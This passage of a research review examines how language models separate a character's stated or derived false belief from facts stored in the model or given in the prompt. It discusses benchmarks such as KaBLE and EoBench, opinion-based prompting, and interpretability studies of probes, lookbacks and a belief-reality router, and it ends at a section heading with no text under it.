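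A reader could sort the replies by hand into those that acknowledge the belief, those that correct the claim without saying what the user thinks, and those that deny that the user thinks it. Only denials would count as evidence of contamination. An experimenter could also replace the odd question with a useful one, such as "If a quiz asked me what share of the brain humans use, what would I answer?" A model that predicts "10%" has attributed the belief correctly, even if it adds that the figure is wrong. The prediction has to come before any correction, because a user who has just learned the truth might answer differently.

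### "In Bob's opinion"

Two years before the published KaBLE study, researchers were using a believer to solve a practical problem. Someone who gives a model a document usually wants answers from the document, and models of the time often answered from memory. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, tried turning the document into somebody's statement. Their "opinion-based prompt" has the form

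> Bob said, "[passage]" Q: [question] in Bob's opinion? A:

They altered passages from Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, by replacing the true answer with another name of the same type. One passage about the 2017 Super Bowl named Bosco as the halftime performer instead of Lady Gaga. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a passage, so the text in each item contradicted a fact the model had stored. If the prompt doesn't mention Bob, this is a plain knowledge conflict of the kind that the circuit studies used. When the prompt attributes the passage to Bob, the question is about what he said, so "Lady Gaga" is a wrong answer.

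The measure was the *memorisation ratio*, the share of original answers among all answers that match either the original or the substitute:

memorisation ratio = original / (original + substituted)

In GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), 32.1% of replies to the plain prompt contained the original answer and 59.0% contained the substituted one, so the ratio of the original answer's percentage to the sum of the two was 32.1 / 91.1, or 35.2%. Putting Bob in the prompt lowered this ratio to 11.0%.

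The phrase "in Bob's opinion" also tells the model where to look for the answer, which may explain part of the drop. Zhou and colleagues tested a phrase that can do this without mentioning a believer, "based on the given text". They also ran the prompts on relation extraction, in which the model reads a sentence and picks the relation it states between two named things, such as a person and an employer. The table gives the memorisation ratios for prompts without worked examples.

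| Prompt | GPT-3.5, questions | Llama-2-7B-chat, questions | GPT-3.5, relations | Llama-2-7B-chat, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 44.6% | 22.5% | 81.6% |
| "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 26.4% | 24.6% | 83.5% |
| "in Bob's opinion" | 11.0% | 16.4% | 20.5% | 75.4% |

For GPT-3.5, pointing to the text lowered the ratio by 18.6 points on the questions, and Bob's prompt lowered it by another 5.6. About three quarters of the improvement therefore did not require a believer. For Llama-2, Bob's prompt lowered the ratio by a further 10 points, about a third of the total improvement. The belief frame seems to have had some effect of its own, but a much smaller one than the headline comparison suggests.

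The advantage also depended on what else was in the prompt. When the researchers added worked examples that followed altered passages, GPT-3.5's ratio fell to 7.0% with the plain prompt, 4.9% with the pointer to the text and 3.9% with Bob, so naming Bob lowered the ratio by one percentage point compared with the pointer. When the examples used unaltered passages, the three ratios rose to 53.3%, 41.0% and 32.1%. A model could answer all of those examples correctly from memory, which may have led it to keep answering that way.

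In relation extraction, mentioning Bob lowered GPT-3.5's ratio by only 2 points, and pointing to the text raised it slightly. Perhaps neither phrase told the model much because a request to classify the relation in a sentence is already about the text. That explanation does not fit Llama-2 well, since its ratio stayed above 75% whatever the wording. Llama-2 was bad at the task, and without worked examples or extra instructions it picked the substituted relation in at most about a fifth of cases.

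Even with Bob in the prompt, GPT-3.5 still named the original answer in 9.8% of its replies about Bob's opinion, although the text gave his claim in full. Its replies contained Bob's answer 91.3% of the time on unaltered passages, where he was right, and 79.4% of the time on altered ones, where he was wrong. That 12-point gap is close to the 15.5% fall that KaBLE later found for James and Mary in older models, but the tasks differ too much to draw conclusions from the similarity.

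Some of that is probably contamination, but the measure has the same weakness as KaBLE's. It checks whether a reply *contains* an answer, and a reply such as "Bob says Bosco, but it was Lady Gaga" contains both. Only 24.9% of replies matched the substituted name exactly, so most were longer than the bare answer. The passages were also edited by swapping names, so the Super Bowl passage still credits "Bosco" with Lady Gaga's album *Joanne*. A reader who knows the album might reasonably suspect a mistake in the quotation.

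These results come from models that are long obsolete, and the knowledge-conflict experiment does not seem to have been repeated on current ones. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, reused the opinion prompt to test whether a model would decline to answer when the relevant fact had been removed from a set of documents on Singapore government policy. In that test Bob has said nothing on the subject, whereas in the altered passages he has said something false. Zhou and colleagues had also found a large effect on declining. When the documents lacked the answer to a question about recent news, GPT-3.5 chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time with the plain prompt, 65.3% with the pointer to the text and 83.3% when the text was attributed to Bob.

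### When someone's mistake changes the model's own answer

A character's false belief can also leak into what the model itself says about the world. If a user mentions that their brother believes the capital of France is London, the model's answer to "Is Paris the capital of France?" should still be yes. Du and colleagues measured this with EoBench and found that reported beliefs influence models' answers less than most other phrasings of a falsehood.

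EoBench takes its facts from PopQA, a set of questions built on Wikidata, and pairs each with a wrong answer of the same type. Counting every phrasing of every wrong answer, there are 65,778 prompts. After each prompt, the model answers two questions, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" It counts as having followed the prompt only if it says no to Paris and yes to London, and as having relied on its memory only if it gives the opposite answers. Asking both questions prevents a general tendency to answer "no" from being mistaken for either result. EoBench also uses the same pair of questions to check which facts a model already knows.

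The *context-following rate* is the number of cases in which the model followed the prompt, divided by the number in which it did either:

context-following rate = prompt / (prompt + memory)

The context-following rate is one minus the memorisation ratio, which is the share of answers that come from memory. A question about Bob's opinion should be answered from the prompt, but a question about France should be answered from memory, even when it follows a remark about what somebody's brother believes. The ideal context-following rate for the second kind of question is therefore zero.

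Du and colleagues ranked the phrasings by this rate within each model. Belief reports, counterfactuals, questions such as "Isn't London the capital of France?" and weak claims that London "might be" the capital all ranked significantly low, while child-directed speech ranked high. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed false prompts less than smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models mostly followed them less than base models, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1% more.

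A low rank is encouraging, but it is only relative and doesn't show how often a brother's opinion changes a model's answer from Paris. The rate also excludes any pair of answers that fits neither pattern, including yes to both cities. That is sensible for most purposes, but here it removes a case worth examining, because a model that had partly merged the brother's view with its own might say yes to both.

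The low rank is also hard to interpret because it has at least two possible causes. The model may represent the brother's belief separately from its own information about France. Or the word "believes" may only make the claim sound doubtful, as "might" does, which would not require the model to represent the brother at all.

### What the verb "thinks" gives away

In English, "John thinks it's raining" often suggests that it isn't, or at least that the speaker wouldn't vouch for it. A speaker who knew it was raining could have said "John knows it's raining". Linguists call this kind of suggestion an *anti-presupposition*, in contrast to the presupposition of "knows", which commits the speaker to the claim being true.

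Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on passages about moved objects. Half of the passages end with "thinks the book is in the", and the other half with "looks for the book in the". Models were more likely to choose the old location after "thinks", even when the character had watched the move. The researchers then found the same effect in their human data. "Thinks" made the odds of choosing the old location roughly 2.8 times as high in people and roughly 2.9 times as high in the median model. The effect was stronger in larger models.

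The human effect was thus at the 49th percentile of the model effects. By contrast, whether the character had seen the move affected people more than it affected any of the models. Trott and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the hint in "thinks" from text in which "X thinks P" often goes with a false or uncertain P. Working out what someone has seen takes more than learning this pattern. The researchers add that the model must also have learned to represent how likely P is to be true. In their passages the story gave that information, so the experiment does not show whether a stored fact triggers the same effect.

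If it does, the verb would complicate most of the results in this section. It offers an alternative explanation for the low rank of belief reports in EoBench, and it could account for part of the 5.6-point advantage of "in Bob's opinion" over "based on the given text", since "in Bob's opinion" carries a similar hint that others may disagree. KaBLE gives some reason to doubt that models handle these verbs as people do. Dolan reports that when a prompt said someone *knew* something false, most models failed to point out that nobody can know a falsehood.

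Changing the verb would separate the explanations. A test could compare "My brother believes the capital is London" with "My brother told the class that the capital is London", which attributes the claim to him without the hint that "believes" gives. Repeating the pair with an invented country would isolate the verb's effect.

The hint also affects measurements of contamination. A stored fact that leaks into Anna's belief pulls the answer towards Canberra, while "Anna thinks" pushes it away from whatever the model takes to be true. These effects can partly cancel, so measured contamination may be lower in a test that always uses "thinks" than in one where the model must say which city Anna would write on an envelope to the Australian parliament.

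## How models keep a character's belief apart from reality internally

After reading "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", a capable model answers "blue" to a question about Anna and "red" to a question about the cup. Researchers have a fairly detailed account of how open models of moderate size do this. The account fits facts stated in the prompt, such as the cup's color, much better than facts learned in training, such as the capital of Australia, because nearly all the experiments define "reality" as what the prompt presents as real.

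### Probes for a character and an all-knowing observer

The first internal evidence came from probes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used BigToM, a set of false-belief stories built from templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained some probes on these outputs to predict whether an all-knowing observer would think the statement true, and others to predict whether Noor would.

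In Mistral-7B-Instruct, many attention heads encoded the observer's answer. Most heads were no better than chance on Noor's answer, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

The result for Noor is more informative than the result for the observer. The coworker swaps the milk in both versions, so the observer's answer depends only on which milk the statement names. Noor's answer also depends on whether she saw the swap. "Almond" is true for her if she saw it and false if she missed it, and "oat" is the reverse. A linear probe can't compute this from separate signals for the named milk and for what Noor saw, so where the probe succeeds, the model has already combined them.

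Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated this probing on 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models. Probes could read the observer's answer in the first few layers, and even the Pythia model with 70 million parameters reached 95%. The character's answer emerged only in the intermediate layers, with accuracy of around 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. The observer's answer is much easier to compute, which alone would produce this order, so the order doesn't show that a model represents reality first and works out the character's view afterwards. Adding ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement made the character's answer harder to read, while accuracy for the observer stayed at about 95% or above.

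Both groups also *steered* the models by adding a chosen vector to their activations. Steering Mistral towards "true for Noor" had almost no effect. Steering it towards "true for Noor and false for the observer" raised its accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66%, and the share of stories where it got both versions right from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of steering raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74% but lowered true-belief accuracy from 73% to 63%. The share where it got both right hardly changed (37% to 38%), so steering seems mostly to have made DeepSeek favour the outdated answer.

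Bortoletto and colleagues did better with a different method, which raised the share with both answers right from 47% to 91% in Llama-2-13B-chat. But accuracy also rose from 84% to 97% on stories in which the character is right, so their vector may capture something about answering these questions correctly, not only about taking another person's perspective.

### Binding a belief and reading it back

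Probes and steering show that a model has information about Noor's view and that this information can affect its answers, but they don't explain how the model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced those steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In the paper's stories, Bob might fill a bottle with beer while Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

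The mechanism they found is a *lookback*, which works like a cloakroom ticket. The model makes two copies of a label. One copy stays beside information that the model may need later, and the other travels to the place where the question arises. Attention matches the copies and fetches the information. For a question about Bob's bottle, the steps are as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for Bob and the bottle carry *ordering IDs*, which mark them as the first character and the first object in the story.
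2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "beer" holds copies of these IDs, along with an ID that marks beer as the first drink. This binds Bob, the bottle and the beer together.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so their IDs also reach the final token, by about layer 34. Attention matches them to the copies at "beer" and brings back the drink's ID, but not yet the word "beer".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the ID to find the first drink in the story and fetches the word itself.

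Prakash and colleagues tested the last two steps by copying the final token's activation from one story into another. The story that received the activation had beer first and coffee second, and its right answer was "coffee". The other story had new drinks and the opposite order of characters, and its right answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied the activation after layer 56, the answer became "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At that stage the activation evidently represented "the first drink", which was beer in the coffee story.

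If the text says that Carla can watch Bob, another lookback adds information about Bob to what the model attributes to Carla. The researchers are less certain exactly what information this step retrieves.

In these stories, Bob is right about his own bottle and ignorant of Carla's cup, so the main experiments concern ignorance more than false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM, where characters like Noor hold false beliefs.

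Sahin and colleagues provide more direct evidence from false beliefs. They studied how the heads that detect an outdated belief in Qwen2.5-14B influence the later heads that retrieve the answer. They computed the average difference between activations on false-belief and true-belief prompts just before layer 42. Subtracting this difference on false-belief prompts made 26 retrieval heads attend more to the object's current location than to its old one. Adding it on true-belief prompts made them attend more to the old location. The difference thus seems to direct attention to a place in the text, as the ordering IDs do. Changing only these heads' attention moved the answer in the same direction but less than adding or subtracting the difference did, so the difference probably has other effects too.

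### A value slot and a router

Noor's belief about the milk is a derived belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) covers stated beliefs as well, using sentences much like the one about Anna's cup. It argues that models hold the colour in a *value slot* and that a separate *router*, at the end of the question, selects whether the model reads out the believed colour or the real one.

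Their basic experiment copies a small part of the model's internal state from one run into another. In the first run, the model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and, when asked what Anna thinks, answers "blue". In the second, the colour is red. When the researchers copy that part of the second run into the first and change nothing else, the answer becomes "red", so the copied part carried the colour.

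An activation in these models has thousands of dimensions, and researchers use training to find the small set of directions within it, called a *subspace*, to swap between runs. *Distributed alignment search* adjusts the subspace until the swap changes the answer as intended, while the model stays fixed. The researchers then test the subspace on new items.

Stated and derived beliefs largely shared the same subspace. A derived belief is one the model must infer from what a character saw, as when Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red. In the base models, a subspace trained on one kind of belief had 74–97% as much control over the other kind as over its own. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this figure was 89% for a subspace trained on derived beliefs and tested on stated ones, but only 47% for one trained on stated beliefs and tested on derived ones. The two kinds also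 differ in how the colour gets into the slot. Changing whom Carol could see changed the derived belief in about 99% of cases, whereas adding a sentence about who saw what left a stated belief unchanged in 95–100% of cases.

Steele and colleagues used prompts that gave both the colour Anna believes the cup to be and its real colour, in random order. A subspace trained on questions about Anna also controlled answers about the real cup. It kept 95% of its effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B, compared with about 3% for a random subspace. The slot therefore encodes "blue" in much the same way whether blue is what Anna believes or what is true, without tagging it as a belief.

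The "slot" is a format that beliefs and reality share, not a single box. The model needs both colours, and the researchers think it re-reads them from the text when a question comes. The slot has no tag marking a colour as belief or reality, but in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the colour word carries that information outside the directions that control the colour. A separate probe could tell perfectly whether a colour came from the belief clause or the reality clause.

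The researchers looked for the router at the last token of the question. Suppose the prompt says that the cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, and the model is about to complete "The cup is" with "red". They copied a small component into that token from another prompt, which might report someone's belief that a hat is green. The answer would become "green" if this component carried a colour, and "blue" if it only selected the belief. In every case, the answer changed to the believed colour, which is "blue" in this example. A component from a prompt about reality changed answers from the believed colour to the real one.

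The belief and reality routers are distinct. Using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the correct router's effect, just under the 30% limit the researchers had set before the Mistral and OLMo runs.

They also removed the routers from ordinary runs, without copying anything in. The table shows how often the models answered correctly before and after.

| Model | Questions about the belief | Questions about reality |
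|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0.0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

The answers shifted towards the other colour in the prompt, so the models still understood the text but could no longer choose between the colours. Removing a random subspace of the same size had little effect.

The router changed the answer without strengthening either colour. This is good evidence that the model uses frame separation rather than override when the prompt states what is real.

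Models with about 7 billion parameters could reliably keep a character's belief about a colour separate from the real colour, but models with 3 billion could not. Base models of the larger size needed a few worked examples to stop them from repeating the last colour mentioned.

### Reality as the default

When the question was just "The cup is", with no mention of Anna or reality, models gave the real colour in 75–100% of cases. That is the right answer, because an English sentence without "Anna thinks" in front of it is normally a statement about how things are.

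Steele and colleagues gave models prompts in which Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows that it is red, followed by "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". When models were wrong, they tended to give the true colour, as the base version of Qwen2.5-7B usually did. It got only 9% right, while the instruction-tuned version got 94%. These errors resemble contamination, but the true colour comes from the prompt, not the model's weights.

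One might suppose that reality is what a model falls back on when no router is active. The removal experiment points against this, because questions about reality also failed once the reality router was gone. Reading out the real colour seems to need a signal of its own. (Deleting a component is a crude test, though. Setting a direction to zero may itself push the model towards one answer.)

The default could be to whatever the model treats as true, or to whatever the text presents as true. Suppose a prompt says "Anna believes the capital of Australia is Sydney" and then asks for the capital in a question that doesn't mention Anna. A model with the first default should answer "Canberra". A model with the second might answer "Sydney", because the text presents no capital as true and Sydney is the only city it mentions. The cup experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because their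 prompts always include the real colour.

### One router for beliefs, paintings and the past

A belief is one of several ways a text can describe something other than the actual present. A cup can also be green in a painting or a dream, or have been green yesterday. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether models handle these cases separately. They trained a subspace to control the colour in one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", then applied it unchanged to others, such as "Alice believes the cup is green" or "Yesterday the cup was green".

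They report the result as a transfer index:

transfer index = (effect on other contexts − effect of a random subspace) / (effect on its own context − effect of a random subspace)

An index of 0 means the subspace works no better elsewhere than a random one, and 1 means it works as well elsewhere as in the context it came from. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.7 or more would count as a shared mechanism. Falcon barely reached that threshold, and at least one of its three runs fell below it. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

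A more serious concern is that all three models have about 3 billion parameters, and the belief study found that models of that size can't yet keep a believed colour and a real one apart. Steele and colleagues did check that the component selects a context without carrying a colour in Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they describe that check only for paintings. So the evidence that beliefs have a router comes mostly from larger models, while the evidence that beliefs share a router format with fiction, counterfactuals and the past comes from smaller ones.

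Nested contexts add a complication. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", larger models reused the value slot but had a separate router for the past belief. "Alice might believe the cup is blue" often failed altogether, with models giving the colour that the text presented as actual. (The study also reports that different subspaces control the colour a model states and the conclusions it draws from that colour.)

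If models represent a fictional world's facts and a character's false beliefs in the same format, researchers could experiment on a novel in which Sydney really is the capital of Australia and learn something about how models represent a character who wrongly thinks it is.

### Does the model itself use the router?

Researchers found both the slot and the router through a search. When a researcher trains a subspace to change a model's answer, it may do so even if the model never uses that subspace on its own. Steele and colleagues discuss a stronger version of this worry from Sutter and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

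Some of the companion study's results make the worry reasonable. A direction computed by averaging the difference between two kinds of context controlled the answer in 58% of cases, the same as a random direction. A single trained direction reached 88%, and four reached 100%. Averaging may mix the relevant signal with irrelevant ones, or training may have created most of the effect.

The researchers reply that they allow only linear subspaces, which excludes the flexible mappings behind the general argument, and that they compare every effect with that of random subspaces. They also point out that the belief subspace controls reality too, and works for both stated and derived beliefs, although they did not train it to do either. This is a fair point, but the answers always come from a small set of colours (or, in one check, materials) and the test items use the same few templates as the training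 items, so a shared encoding of "blue" may not be very surprising.

I find the removal experiment more convincing. Deleting the routers from an ordinary run reduced correct answers almost to zero in two model families, which suggests that the models normally use them. A router trained on "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it isn't specific to one verb.

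One of their checks failed in the Qwen models. Copying a belief component into a question that is already about a belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. In Mistral the check was uninformative, because the belief component preserved the answer in 67% of cases and a random component did so in 63%. The researchers attribute this to donor prompts that put the model in a slightly unnatural state. The evidence is strong that something at the end of the question selects between belief and reality, but the subspace they found may only approximate it.

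How the router relates to lookbacks is also unsettled. Steele and colleagues suggest the router may be close to the pointer a lookback uses, but they have not tested whether the router works by directing attention.

### From a stated colour to a stored capital

Suppose the prompt reads "Anna believes the capital of Australia is Sydney", with nothing about the real capital, and the question is "In fact, the capital of Australia is". The same router could produce "Canberra" only if several assumptions of the cup experiments also held here.

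The model would first have to recall Canberra, despite having just read another city named as the capital. It would also need to store Canberra where the router can reach it. An ordering ID can pick out "the first drink" because the drink is a word in the story. Canberra isn't in the story, so it has no place in the order, but "Australia" does. Studies of factual recall suggest that early layers add a country's attributes to the token that names it, so attention might retrieve Canberra from "Australia" much as it retrieves beer from "beer". The router would then select between the token that names Anna's city and the "Australia" token.

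The format would also have to match, because a router that works on a city from the text may do nothing to a recalled city if the value slot encodes them in different sets of directions. Finally, the selection must happen before the model has settled on an answer. This is plausible because, in the work on plain knowledge conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B seemed to select its source several layers before the answer became likely.

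A direct test would check whether the router found in the cup prompts can also select the model's own knowledge. The experimenter would copy the reality component from a cup prompt into the last token of "Anna thinks the capital of Australia is". If the answer changes from "Sydney" to "Canberra", the component must have selected the model's own knowledge, because neither prompt contains "Canberra". If the answer stays "Sydney", the router may work only between values that the text supplies.

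The prompt should also mention a third city in passing, such as by saying that Ben lives in Perth. If the answer changed to "Perth", that would show that the component only makes the model use the other city in the text. The opposite swap, copying a belief component into the question about the real capital, should change the answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney". Removing the belief router is also worth trying, because in the cup prompts this shifted OLMo-2 towards the colour that the text presented as real, and here the text doesn't present any city as the real capital.

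No published study appears to have run this test. The closest is the work on stored facts by Wang and colleagues. They used a small classifier on the model's activations to identify whether a question was about belief or reality, and their automated system then amplified the separate heads it had found for that kind of question. This produced net gains of 15.3% in Pythia-410M, 8.8% in Pythia-1B and 3.5% in Pythia-2.8B, compared with at most 3.1% from adding a hint to the prompt.

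In one example, the prompt says that James wrongly believes malaria is treated with antibiotics. Amplifying the reality heads helped the model give the true answer when it was asked about the facts. In another, a speaker believes that hydrogen has atomic number 3. When asked what the speaker thinks, the unmodified model answered "1", and amplifying the belief head changed this to "3". The "1" looks like contamination from the model's own knowledge. It is hard to attribute to a habit of correcting users, because the Pythia models are base models.

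Some components in these models favour a stored fact over a value in the prompt, others do the reverse, and the result depends on which are stronger. Favouring one source over the other is part of what a router would have to do. But the outside classifier chose which heads to amplify, so the gains don't show that the model has its own switch for making this choice. The heads might also carry particular answers. Wang and colleagues did not report copying a component from a prompt about something else to see whether it selects without bringing its own value along, which was the decisive check for the cups.

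Their training results suggest another difference from the cups example. Pythia-1B was already good at reporting a character's belief after 2,000 training steps, but its ability to state the real fact after reading the conflicting belief developed later and more gradually. Copying a word from the prompt is enough to report the belief but not to state the fact. In the cups example, copying is enough to answer either question because both colours are in the text.

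Counterfactual statements raise the same problem, though they involve no character's belief. To complete "If Sydney were the capital of Australia, the parliament would be in", a model has to set aside a stored fact, but it might answer "Sydney" only because the word is nearby. According to Steele and colleagues, Li and colleagues found in 2023 that models override world knowledge in counterfactual conditionals largely because of surface cues in the wording. Steele and colleagues say their own controls rule out this kind of explanation. That seems right for their stimuli, but no model has a stored fact about the colour of the cup they describe. The controls show that a model can represent an imagined colour and a real one side by side when it has just read both, which doesn't affect Li and colleagues' finding about world knowledge.

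Research on stated beliefs that contradict stored facts is also beginning to examine models' internals. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) studies whether a model checks a claim when asked only whether the user believes it. It extends the KaBLE questions from "believe" to 18 verbs, compares instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking, and intervenes on attention while the model writes its answer. It would be useful to add instructions that forbid checking to the router experiment, because they should stop a model from volunteering "Canberra" as a correction. If the copied reality component still produced "Canberra" under them, a habit of correcting people would be a much less likely explanation.

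## What else a mistaken character believes

If a story says that Anna thinks whales are fish, a model can report her belief by copying the word "fish". If asked whether she thinks whales have gills, which the story doesn't mention, the model has to combine her mistake with stored facts about fish and leave out stored facts about whales. Stored facts therefore have more opportunity to contaminate beliefs the model has to derive than beliefs the story states.

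### Gills, eggs and milk

| Question about whales | What follows from "whales are fish" | What a person with this mistake would probably say | Whale biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they breathe through gills? | Yes, if Anna thinks all fish do | Yes, unless she knows that whales come up for air | No |
| Do they lay eggs? | Yes, if Anna thinks all fish do | Yes | No |
| Do they nurse their young? | No, if Anna thinks no fish does | No, or she has never thought about it | Yes |

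Each of these answers depends on something Anna believes besides "whales are fish", and a well-informed person might not share that other belief. For example, guppies and many sharks give birth to live young, so an aquarium keeper could think whales are fish without concluding that they lay eggs.

People also believe facts that fit badly with their mistakes. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, knows that whales have lungs and warm blood, but still insists that a whale is "a spouting fish with a horizontal tail". He would answer the questions about gills and milk much as a biologist would.

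So, as with the Australian parliament, a factually correct answer on Anna's behalf doesn't prove contamination. An experimenter could reduce the doubt by adding that Anna thinks every fish breathes only through gills. Someone could hold both beliefs without connecting them, but few people would miss the connection when asked directly. Asking all three questions also helps. Anna's likely answers are yes, yes and no, so a model that always says yes gets one wrong, and a model that answers from whale biology gets all three wrong.

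If the property were invented, the model would have no stored answer about whether whales have it. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) uses the made-up word "daxable" for this purpose. It found that models extend a property from a category to its members based partly on how they classify things and partly on how similar the things are. Because whales look like fish, a model that reads that fish are daxable might say Anna thinks whales are daxable without taking her mistake into account. A character who thinks hedgehogs are fish would make a cleaner test, because hedgehogs don't look like fish.

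### One false belief among many true ones

Philosophers have asked how many of a person's other beliefs can differ from ours before we can no longer say what the person believes. Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that a belief gets its content from its place in a pattern of other beliefs. Some ancient people are said to have believed the earth was flat, but Davidson doubted that their belief was clearly about the earth if they didn't think of it as a large, solid body that circles a star. Likewise, if Anna thought whales were small and grew on trees, we would suspect that she meant something else by "whale". To identify one mistake, we have to assume that the person agrees with us about much else. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, an interpreter therefore assumes that a speaker is right about most things.

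In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stephen Stich described Mrs T, an elderly woman who had lost much of her memory. She still said that McKinley was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. Most people hesitate to say that she believed it. Stich concluded that we attribute a belief by comparing the person with ourselves, and that the comparison gradually breaks down as the person's other beliefs become less like ours.

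Both views imply that a model should credit Anna with most of what it knows about whales, such as that they live in the sea. This default attribution becomes contamination only on questions that her mistake affects, and neither philosopher offers a rule for identifying those questions. For example, fish hearts have two chambers and whale hearts have four, but most people who thought whales were fish would have no opinion about the number.

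*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes the same problem in text prediction. A model continuing the sentence "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" has to predict what else the author believes, although hardly anyone in its training data believes rutabagas are sentient.

Some beliefs tend to go together in real people, and models capture some of these patterns. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) gave role-playing agents an opinion on one topic and compared their other opinions with a human survey. The match improved greatly on topics that the survey had shown to be related, but not on the rest. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could predict if users of a debating site would agree with a claim. The average score was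 50.5 with no information about the user, which is near chance, and only 56.5 when the prompt listed the user's earlier positions. These low scores suggest that small models would often be wrong about Anna's other beliefs even if nothing leaked. They are not evidence of contamination, because many of the claims are matters of opinion that no stored fact can settle.

### Reasoning from a false premise

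A model might be asked, "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, it has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Questions about Anna's whales also require a model to set aside one fact and keep another.

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) told GPT-4o and GPT-5 to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether a further effect would follow. When the assumption agreed with common knowledge (heavy rain causes flooding, so does it damage infrastructure?), the models were right at least 90% of the time. When it added something new (heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, so does it improve his health?), they were right 60–75% of the time. When it contradicted common knowledge (heavy rain makes deserts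 expand, so does it help cacti grow?), accuracy fell to about 50%, which is what guessing would give. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90% but helped very little with contradictions.

The high scores on the first kind of question suggest that the models had stored most of the facts involved. But the contradictory questions are odd, and a careful reader might hesitate to say that rain "logically" causes cactus growth when one link in the chain is absurd. The standard prompt also included the instruction to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which nearly invites the models to use stored knowledge. And the premise was a hypothetical, not anyone's belief. A belief might be easier to reason from, because the model doesn't have to accept it, or harder, because the model must also judge whether the believer would draw the conclusion.

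Yamin and colleagues suspect that training for factual accuracy makes production models rely on stored facts even when a premise contradicts them. To exclude that influence, they trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts. When they later fine-tuned these models on counterfactual questions, the models learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, even when it was irrelevant. When they instead mixed counterfactual questions into the original training, performance approached 100%. So transformers can learn to override one fact while keeping related facts, at least in a small invented world.

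### Reporting one value and reasoning from another

The value slot and router that Steele and colleagues found may explain how a model reports "fish" for Anna, but they don't guarantee that it will reason from that belief when the next question is about gills.

In their companion study, Steele and colleagues gave models an object's colour and a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the person it chose, then measured how each affected both answers.

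| Subspace trained to change | Qwen2.5-3B: colour changed | Qwen2.5-3B: person changed | Falcon3-3B: colour changed | Falcon3-3B: person changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| The person chosen | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

After the colour swap, Qwen would call a blue cup red but still send it to Anna, as the rule requires for blue cups. The researchers conclude that the value a model reports and the value it reasons from can be controlled separately. If the same holds for beliefs, a model could say that Anna thinks whales are fish but infer her other beliefs about them from the value "mammal".

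Qwen's clean result may have a less striking explanation. The study intervened at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen and at layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3. By layer 34, Qwen may already have used the colour to choose a person, so a new colour would come too late to affect the choice. In Falcon3, where the swap came earlier, it changed the person about half the time. Repeating the swap at several depths would show whether the model keeps two values or finishes its reasoning before it writes its report.

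The experiment also used a single rule and involved no believer or stored fact, since the prompt gave both the colour and the rule. Pythia-2.8B couldn't apply the rule, so it provides no evidence either way. Behavioural tests by the same group do support a gap between retaining and deriving. With eight objects to track, GPT-4.1 and other large models reported every stated colour correctly and got 90–100% of the colours they had to derive from a rule. Llama-8B got only 31% of the derived colours.

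### Applying a misconception that the prompt describes

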